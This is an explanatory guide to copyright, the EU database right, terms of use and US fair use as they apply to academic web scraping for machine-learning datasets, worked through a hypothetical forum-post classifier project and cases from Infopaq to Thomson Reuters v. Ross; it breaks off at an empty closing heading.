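# Copyright and Terms of Use in Academic Web Scraping for Machine-Learning Datasets

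## What does scraping copy, and which rules apply to it?

In academic web scraping, a researcher's program collects content from web pages. Researchers use it to build datasets of posts, articles or images, often with labels, to train machine-learning models. Nearly all of that material belongs to someone else, and many websites forbid scraping in their terms of use, the contract a site offers its visitors or account holders. Copyright law still allows some copying without a licence. In the United States, researchers rely on fair use, a defence that courts apply by weighing four factors. In the European Union, they rely on exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data. As a precaution, many teams also publish links and labels but not the scraped content.

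Web scraping is nearly as old as the web. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1993 MIT program that followed links from page to page to measure how fast the web was growing. Academics came to need scraping more after Twitter (now X) ended their free access to its application programming interface (API), the official channel through which outside programs request data, in 2023. Comparable access would have cost roughly $500,000 a year. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, which researchers had used to download and analyse public data. Brown and colleagues expected researchers who had lost these channels to scrape instead.

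### An example project

Suppose a joint team from a US university and a German university wants to study how people argue online. The team scrapes 100,000 posts from a forum that anyone can read without an account, but whose terms of use forbid scraping. Annotators label each post for whether it contains a persuasive argument, and the team trains a classifier, a model that sorts new posts by whether they contain one. Nobody plans to make money from the project, but the team wants to publish the data so that other people can check the work and build on it.

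Each university keeps a copy of the posts on its own server. Copyright is territorial, so US law governs the copying in the United States, and German law, which follows EU directives, governs the copying in Germany.

The rights of reproduction and making available come up repeatedly. Reproduction means making a copy of a protected work, and a copy on a research server counts. Making available means offering a work online so that the public can access it when they choose. US law has no single right with that name. It deals with the same conduct through the rights of distribution, display and performance, which *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* lists alongside the rights to reproduce a work and to prepare derivative works.

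| Step | What the team does | Right touched |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A program requests each page and saves it | Reproduction |
| Storage | Servers at both universities hold the posts, with backups | Reproduction, again for every further copy |
| Cleaning | A script strips out page code and duplicates and writes plain text files | Reproduction |
| Annotation | Annotators open the posts and record their labels | None in the labels themselves; reproduction if the labelling software copies the posts |
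| Training | Software loads the posts and fits the classifier to the labels | Reproduction |
| Release | The team uploads the dataset for anyone to download | Making available, plus reproduction on the host's server |

Cleaning counts as copying, even though the team already has the posts. The leading European case involved almost the same steps, with a scanner instead of a scraper. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, scanned newspaper articles, converted the scans to text files, searched the text for keywords and kept a short extract around each hit. According to *Eleven words that axed a thousand trees* (2009), on the intellectual-property blog The IPKat, nobody in the case disputed that the scan was one act of reproduction and the conversion to text another. By the same logic, the team copies each post once when it saves the web page and again when it writes the clean text.

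US law is more lenient about very brief copies. It defines a "copy" as an object in which a work is fixed, and the congressional report on section 102 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* excludes from fixation anything held only momentarily in a computer's memory. This exclusion doesn't help this team much, because its files will stay on a disk for months or years.

Annotation is the one step that can be nearly free of other people's work. A label such as "persuasive: yes" is the researchers' own. But if the dataset also stores the sentence that persuaded the annotators, the annotation contains the poster's words and the team has to treat it like the post. If the German team translated the posts into German before labelling them, it would be making what US law calls derivative works, and national adaptation rights in the EU raise an equivalent problem.

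In training, the copying lies in what the software reads. The finished classifier gives back a yes or a no, so its users never see a post. (Whether a model's stored parameters can amount to a copy is a real dispute about models that generate text. It has much less bite for one that only sorts it.)

Release, the sixth step, makes other people's writing public, whereas the first five can all take place inside the two universities. A team can be entitled to carry out those five steps and still have no right to publish the posts.

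### What copyright protects in a post

US copyright covers "original works of authorship" fixed in a tangible medium, and a post stored on a server meets the fixation requirement. According to the congressional report on Title 17, originality does not require novelty, ingenuity or aesthetic merit, so a hasty, angry post can qualify as readily as a polished essay.

Copyright never covers ideas. Suppose someone posts an argument that the city should charge for street parking, because the free spaces fill up by nine and drivers then circle the block. Anyone may repeat that argument in other words, count how many people make it, or record the fact that the spaces fill up by nine. The poster owns only the wording. The researchers in the example project care about the argument, but their program can only obtain it by copying the protected wording.

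Some posts, such as "+1" or "this", will be too short for copyright to protect. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright* excludes names, titles, slogans and other short phrases, even if they are novel or play on words. In May 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, listed likes, user names and short comments as examples of content that Congress had left outside copyright.

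The European test has no minimum length. A text qualifies if it is the author's own intellectual creation, and in *Infopaq v DDF* (2009) the European Court of Justice held that storing an eleven-word extract can be reproduction in part if those words express that creation. It left the decision on the actual extracts to the Danish courts. The court would not rule out protection even for parts of sentences, according to a passage of the judgment quoted by Out-Law, a legal news service. The two systems could therefore disagree about a clever phrase, because the Copyright Office would reject it for being short, while a German court would ask whether the author had made a creative choice.

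A team probably can't rely very far on the Copyright Office's rule or the California court's remark about short comments to shrink its copyright problem. The rule describes what the Office will register, and the court made its remark in a case about contract and tort claims, without examining any particular comment. Sorting 100,000 posts by originality would be slow, and two careful people would often disagree. Posts that contain an argument also tend to be longer than posts that don't. The sensible working assumption is that copyright covers most of this dataset.

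### Who owns the posts

The person who writes a forum post usually owns the copyright in it. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Websites and Website Content* (2021), treats a user as the author of any original expression he or she creates and posts, and as its owner unless the user has transferred all the exclusive rights in a signed, written agreement. But a user who pastes a newspaper article into a thread does not become its owner, so some of the 100,000 posts will contain work by people who have never visited the forum.

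The forum typically holds a licence. Under X's terms, for example, which the Northern District of California court examined in detail, users keep their rights and grant X a worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free licence to copy, adapt, publish and distribute what they post. A non-exclusive licence protects the company from being sued by its users but gives it no power to exclude anyone else, so a platform in this position generally cannot sue a scraper for infringing copyright in users' posts. X instead brought contract and tort claims against Bright Data, a data-scraping company. Judge William Alsup dismissed the complaint but let X seek permission to amend it.

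Alsup reasoned that if X took ownership of its users' content, it would risk losing the legal protections that US law gives to companies that merely carry other people's content. He thought X "wants it both ways", keeping those protections while charging for access as an owner would.

A website can try to acquire the copyright in its users' contributions through its terms of service. The Copyright Office cites a 2013 federal appeals decision, *Metropolitan Regional Information Systems v. American Home Realty Network*, for the view that accepting terms online can count as a signed transfer. The Office will then register the site as the owner, but only if the site knows and records the names of the people who transferred their rights. It refuses transfers from anonymous or pseudonymous authors, so most forums would not qualify. German law is stricter because an author can grant rights of use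 but cannot sell the copyright itself.

X's licence includes a right to sublicense, so a forum with similar terms could give the example team permission to copy its users' posts, even though it could not sue the team for copying them without permission. The users are the ones who could sue, but the team could not realistically ask them all for permission, because there are up to 100,000 of them and many are known only by a nickname.

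### The EU database right

A forum that owns none of its posts may still have a right in the collection. *Directive 96/9/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1996) created this EU database right, which lawyers call "sui generis" (of its own kind). It defines a database as a collection of independent works, data or other materials that are arranged systematically or methodically and can be accessed individually. A forum with threads, dates and a search box fits that definition.

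To obtain the right, the maker must show a substantial investment, in quality or quantity, in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents. The investment can be money, time or effort. The maker can then prevent extraction, which is the transfer of all or a substantial part of the contents to another medium, and re-utilisation, which is making all or a substantial part available to the public. In the example, the download is the likely extraction and the release is the likely re-utilisation. The right lasts fifteen years, but a substantial new investment in the contents can start a fresh term, so protection for an active forum may never expire.

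Investment in creating data does not count towards the database right. In *Fixtures Marketing v OPAP* (2004), the European Court of Justice found no substantial investment in a football league's fixture list, because the league had created the fixtures itself. CopyrightUser's *Data scraping or mining and protected databases*, a guide to UK copyright and the EU law behind it, points out that somebody who gathered the lists of several leagues might be "obtaining" data. A forum operator looks more like the gatherer, because users write the posts and the operator pays to collect them, remove spam and keep the archive searchable. A court might not accept all of that as the right sort of investment, but a research team would be unwise to rely on a court rejecting it.

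Whether a part is substantial depends partly on how much of the database it makes up. A scrape of 100,000 posts takes 0.2% of a forum that holds 50 million, but two-thirds of one that holds 150,000. A part can also be substantial in quality, which the court measures by the investment that went into it. The directive separately forbids the repeated and systematic extraction of insubstantial parts where this conflicts with the normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably prejudices the maker's legitimate interests. The law firm CMS explains in *Database Right* that the European court asks whether the small takings together reconstruct a substantial part, and that rearranging the data makes no difference. If the 100,000 posts are a substantial part, then taking 500 a night for 200 nights may be no safer than taking them all in an afternoon.

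The right belongs only to European makers, meaning nationals or residents of a member state and companies formed under a member state's law with a real base in the EU. It doesn't protect a forum that a Californian company built and runs from California, even against the German university. Neither US law nor the international copyright treaties provide an equivalent right, as Boiko (2026) observes in *Legality and Challenges of Web Scraping Databases in the European Union*. Before it starts, the German team therefore needs to find out which company invested in the forum and where that company is established.

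### Why one permission is not enough

Three more layers of rules can apply besides copyright and the database right. Terms of use may bind the team as a contract. Technical barriers, such as logins and the CAPTCHA puzzles that screen out bots, can trigger separate laws against circumvention and unauthorised access. Data protection law applies to the personal information in posts, since people write them and are described in them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers public posts as well as private ones, and Brown and colleagues warn that it can apply to a team with no link to Europe if the research monitors the behaviour of people there.

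Each layer protects a different interest and gives a different person grounds to complain. Copyright belongs to the poster, and the database right belongs to whoever invested in the collection. The contract is with the site. Data protection rights belong to the individual whose information it is, whether or not that person wrote the post. The European legislature kept these layers separate on purpose, and Article 13 of the Database Directive leaves copyright, contract and data protection law in force alongside the database right. US judges draw similar lines. In *X Corp.*, the Northern District of California court repeated an earlier ruling that protecting privacy "is not a function of the copyright law".

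Suppose a prolific poster tells the team it may use everything she has posted. Her permission covers the copyright in her own words, but it doesn't affect the forum's terms, the forum's database right, or the rights of the neighbour whose illness she described in one of her posts. Or suppose the forum's owner grants written permission to scrape. That resolves the contract problem, and also the database right if the permission extends that far. If the forum's licence from its users allows sublicensing, the owner may be able to clear the copyright in their posts too. But the newspaper still holds the copyright in the article that somebody pasted into a thread, and the German university still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR for holding the personal information.

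Approval from a university ethics board is not part of any of the five layers. Brown and colleagues note that US boards generally don't consider the legal implications of scraping and lack the expertise to evaluate them. These boards often classify research on public posts as exempt, or as not involving human subjects at all, and a researcher could easily mistake either classification for permission to scrape.

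Conversely, the absence of one right does not mean the absence of the others. Ryanair, the airline, sued PR Aviation, a price-comparison business that scraped its website. The case proceeded on the assumption that neither copyright nor the database right protected the flight data. In a ruling quoted by CopyrightUser, the European Court of Justice held that the directive did not stop Ryanair from restricting the use of the data by contract. Where a database does qualify for the database right, the directive voids any contract term that would stop a lawful user from taking insubstantial parts of it. Because Ryanair's data didn't qualify, that safeguard didn't apply, and the airline could restrict use by contract more freely than if the data had been protected.

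### Publicly visible and free to reuse

The word "public" causes a lot of confusion. A public post is one that anybody can see, while a work in the public domain is one in which nobody holds copyright, perhaps because it has expired or never existed. Almost everything on the example forum is publicly visible, but apart from the "+1"s, very little of it is in the public domain. A post needs no copyright notice or registration to be protected, and its author does not give up any rights by posting it publicly. Reusing a protected post requires a legal ground for the particular use, such as an open licence from the author or a statutory exception.

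Public visibility improves the researchers' position under several of the layers. Many US privacy laws exempt publicly available information, and getting past a password is legally riskier than reading an open page. But people who post publicly may not expect researchers to use their posts. Brown and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes, in which few Twitter users knew that researchers use public tweets.

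## Does US fair use let researchers copy posts to analyse them?

Fair use probably lets researchers copy posts to analyse them, if the copies stay with the researchers. Federal appeals courts have several times let organisations copy whole works without permission to extract information from them, and a university that studies forum posts does much the same thing. But no US court appears to have ruled on an academic dataset of social media posts. In an MIT white paper, *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI*, Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo (2026) found no pending suit against an academic institution over training AI on copyrighted material, even though universities have done a lot of such training.

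The US half of the example team would therefore have to argue from related cases. Fair use is a defence, so once a poster shows that the team copied her work, the team has to prove that the copying was fair.

### The four factors

Section 107 of the Copyright Act, *17 U.S.C. § 107 (Fair Use)* (2022), includes "scholarship, or research" among its examples of purposes that can make a use fair. But a research purpose does not make copying fair by itself. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a case about a rap parody, the Supreme Court treated these examples as general guidance and told courts to weigh four factors together in every case.

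Suppose the post about street parking runs to 300 words and is among those the team scraped.

Factor one is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education. Courts mostly ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. The poster wrote to change her neighbours' minds about parking, while the researchers copy her post to find out what persuasive writing looks like. If they reposted it on another forum to win the same argument, they would be using it for her purpose, and factor one would count against them.

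The second factor is the nature of the copyrighted work. Fair use tends to allow more copying of published and factual works than of unpublished and imaginative ones. The parking post is published and partly factual, so this factor helps the team a little.

The third fair use factor is the amount taken, which judges compare with the purpose of the copying. Copying entire posts can weigh against the team, but a classifier can't learn whether an argument persuades people from only the first half of it. It doesn't need the poster's profile picture or a newspaper article pasted under the post, so saving those weakens the team's case.

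Factor four is the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value. The usual question is whether people would use the copy instead of the original. People don't pay to read the parking post, and they couldn't read it through the classifier.

Courts have no formula for combining the four factors. In a dispute over course readings at Georgia State University, the trial judge weighted them at 25%, 5%, 30% and 40%. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama, told her not to use arithmetic at any step.

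### Does it matter that the research is noncommercial?

Nonprofit educational use helps a fair use claim, even when the copying is not transformative. At Georgia State, staff put excerpts from academic books online for students to read. The copies served exactly the same purpose as the originals, so they were not transformative. But the ruling in Georgetown University Library's *Court Case* decided the first fair use factor in the university's favor for an 11-page chapter, because a nonprofit educational institution had used it for nonprofit education.

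The university won on factor one, but that did not make all its copying fair. The Eleventh Circuit held that factor four weighed strongly against the university for 31 excerpts, because the publishers had proved that they offered digital licences for them. The sums could be tiny, and for the 11-page chapter the publisher would have earned less than $14.89.

In *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015), the federal appeals court that covers New York (the Second Circuit) saw no reason to presume that a nonprofit educational use is fair, since publishers of educational books would lose their income if every school could copy those books for free. The court was also unwilling to presume that a commercial use is unfair. The defendants in two of the leading cases on copying for analysis were companies, and both won.

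### Copying whole works to analyse them

The earliest of those cases concerned Turnitin, a service run by iParadigms that compares student papers with a database to detect plagiarism. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *A.V. ex rel. Vanderhye v. iParadigms, L.L.C*, explains that schools could choose to have Turnitin archive their students' papers for future comparisons. Some high school students objected. According to Weintraub's *Does an Anti-Plagiarism Service Violate Students’ Copyrights?*, an article from a law firm, they wrote disclaimers on their papers refusing permission, but Turnitin archived the papers anyway.

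In 2009 the Fourth Circuit held that Turnitin's archiving of student papers was fair use. Turnitin had not changed the papers, but the court reasoned that a use can be "transformative in function or purpose" (quoted in Sunstein's *Where Have I Seen That Before*). The students wrote the papers for a grade, while Turnitin stored them to catch copying, and nobody at the company read them for their content. The students also complained that archiving would harm the market for their papers, because a buyer who handed one in would get caught. The court thought that this might reduce demand, but Turnitin was not supplying anyone with a substitute paper.

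The students' written refusals did not defeat the fair use defence. Fair use exists for people who don't have permission, so a poster who writes "no scraping" on her profile doesn't settle the copyright question, though she might create a contractual one. The students had also clicked to accept Turnitin's terms, and the trial court enforced those terms against them. Proskauer's *Are Clickwrap Agreements with Minors Enforceable* (2009) notes that the appeals court left that part of the ruling alone.

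#### HathiTrust

The closest precedent for a university is the Second Circuit's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Hathitrust* (2014). Universities founded HathiTrust to hold the digital copies Google had made of their library books. It had about 80 member institutions and more than ten million works. Anyone could search the full text of the collection, but for a book in copyright the results showed only which pages contained a term and how many times it appeared on each. Authors and their associations sued.

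The court called the searchable database "a quintessentially transformative use". It found no evidence that authors write books to make them text-searchable, and it saw little or no resemblance between a page of a book and the list of page numbers a search returns. It considered copying whole books reasonable because the search would not work otherwise. HathiTrust kept four copies of each book, two on servers in different states and two on backup tapes. The court accepted these as sensible precautions against data loss, which supports the case for labs keeping backups.

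The authors suing HathiTrust argued that a market for licensing books for search might develop, and that every free search copy was a lost sale. The Second Circuit answered that lost licence fees count as market harm only if the use substitutes for the original. The authors also warned that hackers might harm the market by stealing the books and releasing them publicly. HathiTrust presented evidence of firewalls, encrypted tapes kept offline, and locked server racks to which nine people had keys. The authors had almost no evidence to rebut this.

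Part of the opinion in *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Hathitrust* should worry researchers who plan to rely on the importance of their work. The trial judge had praised the library's "invaluable contribution to the progress of science", but the appeals judges said that this was the wrong test. They held that a use is transformative if it serves a new function, regardless of how much good it does. They still allowed HathiTrust to give readers with print disabilities full access to the books, although they did not consider that use transformative. They relied mainly on Congress's stated support for such copying and on the near absence of a market for accessible books.

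#### Google Books

Google's own service also showed people some of the text. By 2015 Google had scanned more than 20 million books. One of its tools charted how often a word or phrase had appeared in print over the centuries, and the court treated this kind of text mining as one reason the copying was transformative.

The hard question was about "snippets", passages of normally an eighth of a page, of which a search displayed up to three. Google permanently blocked about 22% of each book's text from appearing in snippets, and it disabled them for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where one snippet might be all a reader wanted. The authors' lawyers paid researchers to spend weeks extracting as much text as they could. The researchers never got as much as 16% of a book, and the text they got was mostly scattered fragments.

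The Second Circuit ruled for Google. It said that factor three depends less on how much the defendant copies than on how much the public can then see. It conceded that snippets would cost authors some sales, but many of these would be to people who only wanted a fact. A student who needs the year in which Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can get it from a snippet, and copyright doesn't protect that fact. The judges said the question would have been very different if the snippets had revealed a coherent block amounting to 16% of a book.

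Together, these cases fairly clearly support the principle that someone may copy whole works to produce information about them, provided the copying is reasonably necessary for that purpose and readers don't get a usable substitute.

The Authors Guild (2015) challenged the ruling in a petition to the Supreme Court, arguing that the federal appeals courts had split. It said the Third, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits required a transformative use to produce new expression, meaning or message, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth accepted verbatim copying for a new purpose. The Supreme Court declined the case in 2016, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. A team in New York or California can therefore cite more favourable precedents than a team in Atlanta.

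The Second Circuit itself set a limit on fair use in 2018. TVEyes recorded television around the clock, made the broadcasts searchable and let its subscribers watch clips of up to ten minutes. Fox News sued over the clips and won. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, calls the decision "problematic" in MediaWell's interview *Two Questions on Fair Use*. But the ruling seems consistent with the earlier ones, because Fox did not challenge the search function on appeal, and a customer who can watch ten minutes of a programme has much less need to get it from Fox.

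### How *Warhol* narrowed "transformative"

The Supreme Court returned to factor one in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. A magazine later paid her for permission to use the photograph once, as a reference for a portrait by Andy Warhol, but Warhol made a series of portraits from it. After Prince died in 2016, the publisher Condé Nast paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to use another picture from the series on a magazine cover, and paid Goldsmith nothing.

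The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning by turning a vulnerable young man into an icon. Several lower courts had been receptive to similar arguments, but the Supreme Court said that new meaning was not enough by itself. It looked at the use in dispute, the licence to Condé Nast, and found that the photograph and the silkscreen served substantially the same purpose, because both were portraits of Prince used to illustrate magazine stories about him. Schneider and colleagues explain that difference in purpose is now a matter of degree, which courts must weigh against other considerations such as commercialism. A defendant needs some further justification for the copying if their purpose is close to that of the original.

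*Warhol* weakens fair use claims by artists more than claims by people who analyse text. Turnitin, HathiTrust and Google claimed that they used the works for a different purpose, which is what the Court now looks for, rather than that they gave them a new meaning. The *Warhol* majority also cited the Google Books ruling with approval. Go Syfert's citation index page for *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* lists decisions from 2026 in which the Second and Tenth Circuits still rely on the case.

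*Warhol* makes it risky to treat a research project as a single use. The Court ruled against the foundation over one licence and expressed no view on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the portraits. By the same reasoning, a judge could find the team's private copying fair and then consider separately whether the team may publish the posts or sell a product that contains them. Schneider and colleagues argue that the possibility of a later commercial product shouldn't affect how a court judges academic research. *Warhol* gives that argument some support, because a court would analyse the later product separately.

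### Do forum posts fit the principle?

In most respects, forum posts are an easier case than books. Posters have already made them free for anyone to read, and few hope to earn anything from them. The team's purpose differs from the poster's at least as much as Turnitin's differed from the students'. Lemley and Casey (2021) illustrate the general point in *Fair Learning* with road signs. A system that learns to recognise stop signs needs photographs of them, but not for the way the photographer composed or lit the picture. The argument classifier is a slightly harder example because wording can be part of what makes an argument persuasive. Still, it extracts a statistical pattern across thousands of posts, which no single poster owns.

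The factual content of the posts is weak support for the team's fair use claim. All the plaintiffs' books in the Google case were factual, but the Second Circuit did not count this in Google's favour. The judges observed that news reports are factual too, and nobody thinks that people may freely copy and redistribute them.

A more awkward difference is that the team's annotators will read complete posts in order to label them. Nobody read the papers in Turnitin's archive for their content, and HathiTrust's search results showed no text. A poster's lawyer would certainly raise this. The team could reply that the annotators could have read the same posts on the forum for free, so the copies don't replace a purchase, and that a handful of paid annotators is not the public. That reply seems good enough for an open forum. It would be weaker if the team had scraped a subscription newsletter, because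 each annotator might be reading something that other people pay for.

Storing the copies securely also strengthens a fair use claim. The courts ruled for HathiTrust and Google partly because both protected their copies well. A university lab probably doesn't need biometric locks, but a team that leaves 100,000 posts on an open server lets anyone read them there, and would struggle to argue that its copies don't substitute for the originals.

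Lemley told MediaWell that he thinks fair use would support "content analysis of millions or billions of Facebook posts", which he distinguishes from sharing the posts. He is a leading copyright scholar but not a neutral one, since he was also a partner at Durie Tangri, one of the firms that represented Google in the books case, when he wrote *Fair Learning*. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that campaigns for wider access to research and culture, takes a similar view. Writing for the group in *Text and Data Mining under U.S. Copyright Law*, Howard-Sukhil (2024) describes text and data mining research as often fair because it is transformative and does not harm the market for the originals.

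The best support from a less partisan body is a 2021 decision by the Library of Congress, which let university researchers break the digital locks on ebooks and films for text and data mining. The Library reasoned that the mining itself was likely to be fair use. The decision doesn't bind courts, and it concerned works that universities had acquired lawfully, but it is hard to see why copying free forum posts for the same kind of analysis would be less fair.

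### Does the bulk sale of posts create market harm?

The market for posts complicates factor four. Users rarely sell their own posts, but platforms now sell access to them by the million. Reddit agreed in 2024 to license its users' posts to Google, reportedly for about $60 million a year, and X also charges for bulk access. A poster could argue that using posts as data now has a market price, and that a team that scrapes them has avoided paying it.

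Courts sometimes count lost licence fees. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at an oil company photocopied journal articles for their own research, and the Second Circuit weighed against the company the fact that it could have paid for a licence through a clearinghouse. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned similarly about the 31 excerpts at Georgia State. In *Fair Use Factor Four Revisited*, Ginsburg (2024) argues that courts should look beyond whether a copy substitutes for an actual or potential sale, because the statute refers to the "value" of the work as well as its market. On that approach, the price that AI companies pay for posts might be evidence of value that free scraping reduces.

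The reply is that this reasoning is circular, because it assumes the researchers owed a fee, which is what the court has to decide. A copyright owner can offer a licence for almost anything, including quotation in a book review, so if the lost fee always counted as harm, factor four would always favour the owner. The Second Circuit avoided this problem by counting only fees for uses that replace the original. In the HathiTrust case, it therefore did not matter that the libraries might have been willing to pay for a search licence. Two California judges took the same view of licences for AI training in 2025, according to Schneider and colleagues.

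This also explains why Texaco and Georgia State had trouble claiming fair use. In both cases people read the copies, which is what the publishers sold the originals for, so the licence fee replaced an ordinary sale. By contrast, a company that buys bulk access to posts wants data to analyse, and the Second Circuit declined to count lost fees for that sort of use as market harm.

Reddit and X collect the fees for access to posts, and the poster usually gets no share. When a university scrapes posts, the platform may well lose a sale, but generally only the poster can sue for infringement, and the poster has lost almost nothing. This should make a court sceptical of a claim of market harm, though it might not settle the question, because section 107 refers to the market for the work without saying who has to profit from it.

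The other side could also use *Warhol*. If platforms routinely sell posts as research data, a judge might decide that analysis has become one of the ordinary purposes of a post, so the team's purpose is no longer so different. The team would probably answer that people still post to talk to each other, whatever the platform later does with the archive.

The circularity reply seems to be the stronger argument when researchers scrape a forum whose users own their posts. It is much weaker when they scrape news articles, because the publisher owns the copyright, sells data licences itself and can sue. It would not help a team that copied a commercial training dataset to avoid buying it, because that copy would replace a sale.

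### What a losing researcher risks

Universities get sued over copyright, as in the Georgia State and HathiTrust cases. Schneider and colleagues mention another case, in which the home-design company Planner 5D sued Princeton and Facebook in 2020, accusing Princeton researchers of copying its three-dimensional designs for a dataset. But for forum posts, several rules make a large damages award unlikely.

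The first obstacle for a poster who wants to sue is registration. Her copyright doesn't depend on it, but if her post is a work of US origin, she has to register it with the Copyright Office before she can sue, and hardly anyone registers a forum post. A poster whose work counts as foreign can sue without registering.

She can still register after she discovers the scraping, but by then it is usually too late to claim the damages that make such suits worth bringing. US law lets a copyright owner ask for statutory damages, which the court sets without proof of loss. They normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Section 412 of the Copyright Act denies statutory damages and attorney's fees if the infringement began before registration, unless the owner registered within three months of first publishing the work. Without statutory damages,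 an owner has to prove actual losses or point to the infringer's profits, and both are roughly zero for the parking post.

The risk comes from works that other people have pasted into the threads. Suppose the 100,000 posts include 40 newspaper articles that a publisher registered in good time. The minimum statutory damages for those articles would total $30,000, and the ordinary maximum would be $1.2 million. Lemley and Casey name statutory damages as one reason owners might sue over training data. Filtering out long pasted passages before storing the data would reduce this risk with little effort.

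Section 504(c)(2) also protects nonprofit educational institutions, and their employees and agents acting within the scope of their employment. If they infringed copyright but reasonably believed that their use was fair, a court must reduce statutory damages to zero. A professor at a nonprofit university who relied on the HathiTrust ruling would have a good claim to this protection. A team that wants it should write down its reasoning before it starts to scrape, because a memo written before a lawsuit is far more convincing than one written afterwards.

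The rule has gaps. It applies to infringement by reproducing a work, so it fits downloading, storage and training much better than it fits publishing the posts. It doesn't cover a startup that collaborates on the project, and it may not cover a student volunteer who isn't an employee. It also removes only statutory damages, so the copyright owner can still recover any actual loss and ask for an injunction. An injunction might require the team to stop using the posts and destroy its copies, which could harm a research group halfway through a project more than paying damages would.

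State universities have an additional protection that private universities such as Princeton lack. The US Constitution generally protects states from damages suits in federal court, where copyright claims must be brought. In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not validly removed this immunity for copyright. A public university that counts as an arm of its state can therefore usually block a claim for damages.

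The immunity does not prevent an injunction against the officials in charge. This is presumably why the authors in the HathiTrust case sued the presidents of Michigan, California, Wisconsin and Indiana, but sued Cornell, which is private, by name. A copyright owner may also try to sue a researcher personally, and state immunity may not protect the researcher in that case.

Even a winning defence can take years. The authors sued Google in September 2005, and the appeals court ruled in October 2015.

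## What do the US rulings on AI training mean for academic datasets?

In the leading US rulings on AI training, the companies that lost had either built a rival to the work they copied or kept a library of pirated books. A university team that trains a classifier on forum posts does neither, so its fair use claim still looks good. But the first federal appeals court to rule on the subject found against a company whose model generated no text and never showed users the copied material, so the team can no longer rely on those two facts alone.

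### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions for lawyers. The opinions are in the public domain, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each one. ROSS Intelligence built a competing search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from about ten million opinions.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves of the Third Circuit described how ROSS hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos used to train ROSS's model to recognise good answers. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

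The writers based many of the questions on headnotes. If a headnote stated that a landlord who keeps a deposit must give the tenant written reasons, a writer could turn that into a question and label as "great" the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Most of the "great" passages came from those links. ROSS therefore got the editors' wording and much of their judgement about which passage answers which question.

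ROSS's own expert had found that the memo questions closely resembled 2,830 headnotes but differed a lot from the underlying opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts and decided that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of those headnotes, and the ruling covers only these. He had refused in 2023 to decide the case without a jury, but in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) he granted most of Thomson Reuters's motion. The Third Circuit affirmed his decision on 29 September 2026.

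The court rejected ROSS's argument that the headnotes were too close to the opinions to be protected by copyright. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains that the court found enough creativity in the editors' choices of which legal issue each headnote would cover, which facts to include and how to phrase the point. Westlaw tells its editors to keep headnotes to 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's own language. If text written under those constraints is original, then most forum posts that contain an argument are too.

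#### The four factors in Ross

ROSS asked the appeals court whether fair use protected its "internal use" of headnotes to train a search engine that "produced only non-infringing outputs", according to *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, a page on the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The example team would describe its own copying in almost the same words.

On factor one, the court accepted that training was an intermediate step and that this "arguably" made ROSS's use slightly different from Westlaw's. But ROSS used the headnotes to build a platform that helps people find law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for. The court called ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best". The AI governance commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, takes this to mean that putting a model between the copy and the product does not change the purpose of the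 copying.

ROSS relied on the Google Books ruling and on cases that let companies copy software to reach its unprotected functional parts. According to Brinsa, the court answered that Google's search tool could send readers to buy the books, while ROSS meant to replace Westlaw. The software companies had needed to copy, but ROSS could have written its questions from the ten million free opinions, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying". MLex, a legal news service, reported that Judge Emil Bove had noted at the oral argument in June 2026 that ROSS chose not to use those opinions.

 

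Factor two slightly favoured ROSS, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. Bibas had found that factor three favoured ROSS, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler, but the Third Circuit weighed it against ROSS on appeal. The court treated each headnote as a complete work and held that ROSS took more than it needed.

ROSS had argued that it took only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That figure seems to count every headnote ROSS used, since the 2,243 headnotes in the ruling make up only about 0.008%. ROSS Intelligence's *Petition for Certification Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)* (2025) gives 0.076% of more than 28 million, or about 21,000 headnotes, and Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025) reports about 25,000. A small percentage wouldn't help the example team much either. If the team scrapes one post in a thousand, it still copies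 each of those posts in full, and each may have a different owner.

Factor four favored Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. ROSS ran advertisements comparing the two products, and some law firms switched. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted that Bibas had also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters used its data that way. This second theory is a greater risk to researchers because almost any copyright owner can claim that such a market might develop. The theory is also open to the circularity objection. Brinsa attributes the appeals court's finding to the rival product.

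#### What a research team shares with ROSS

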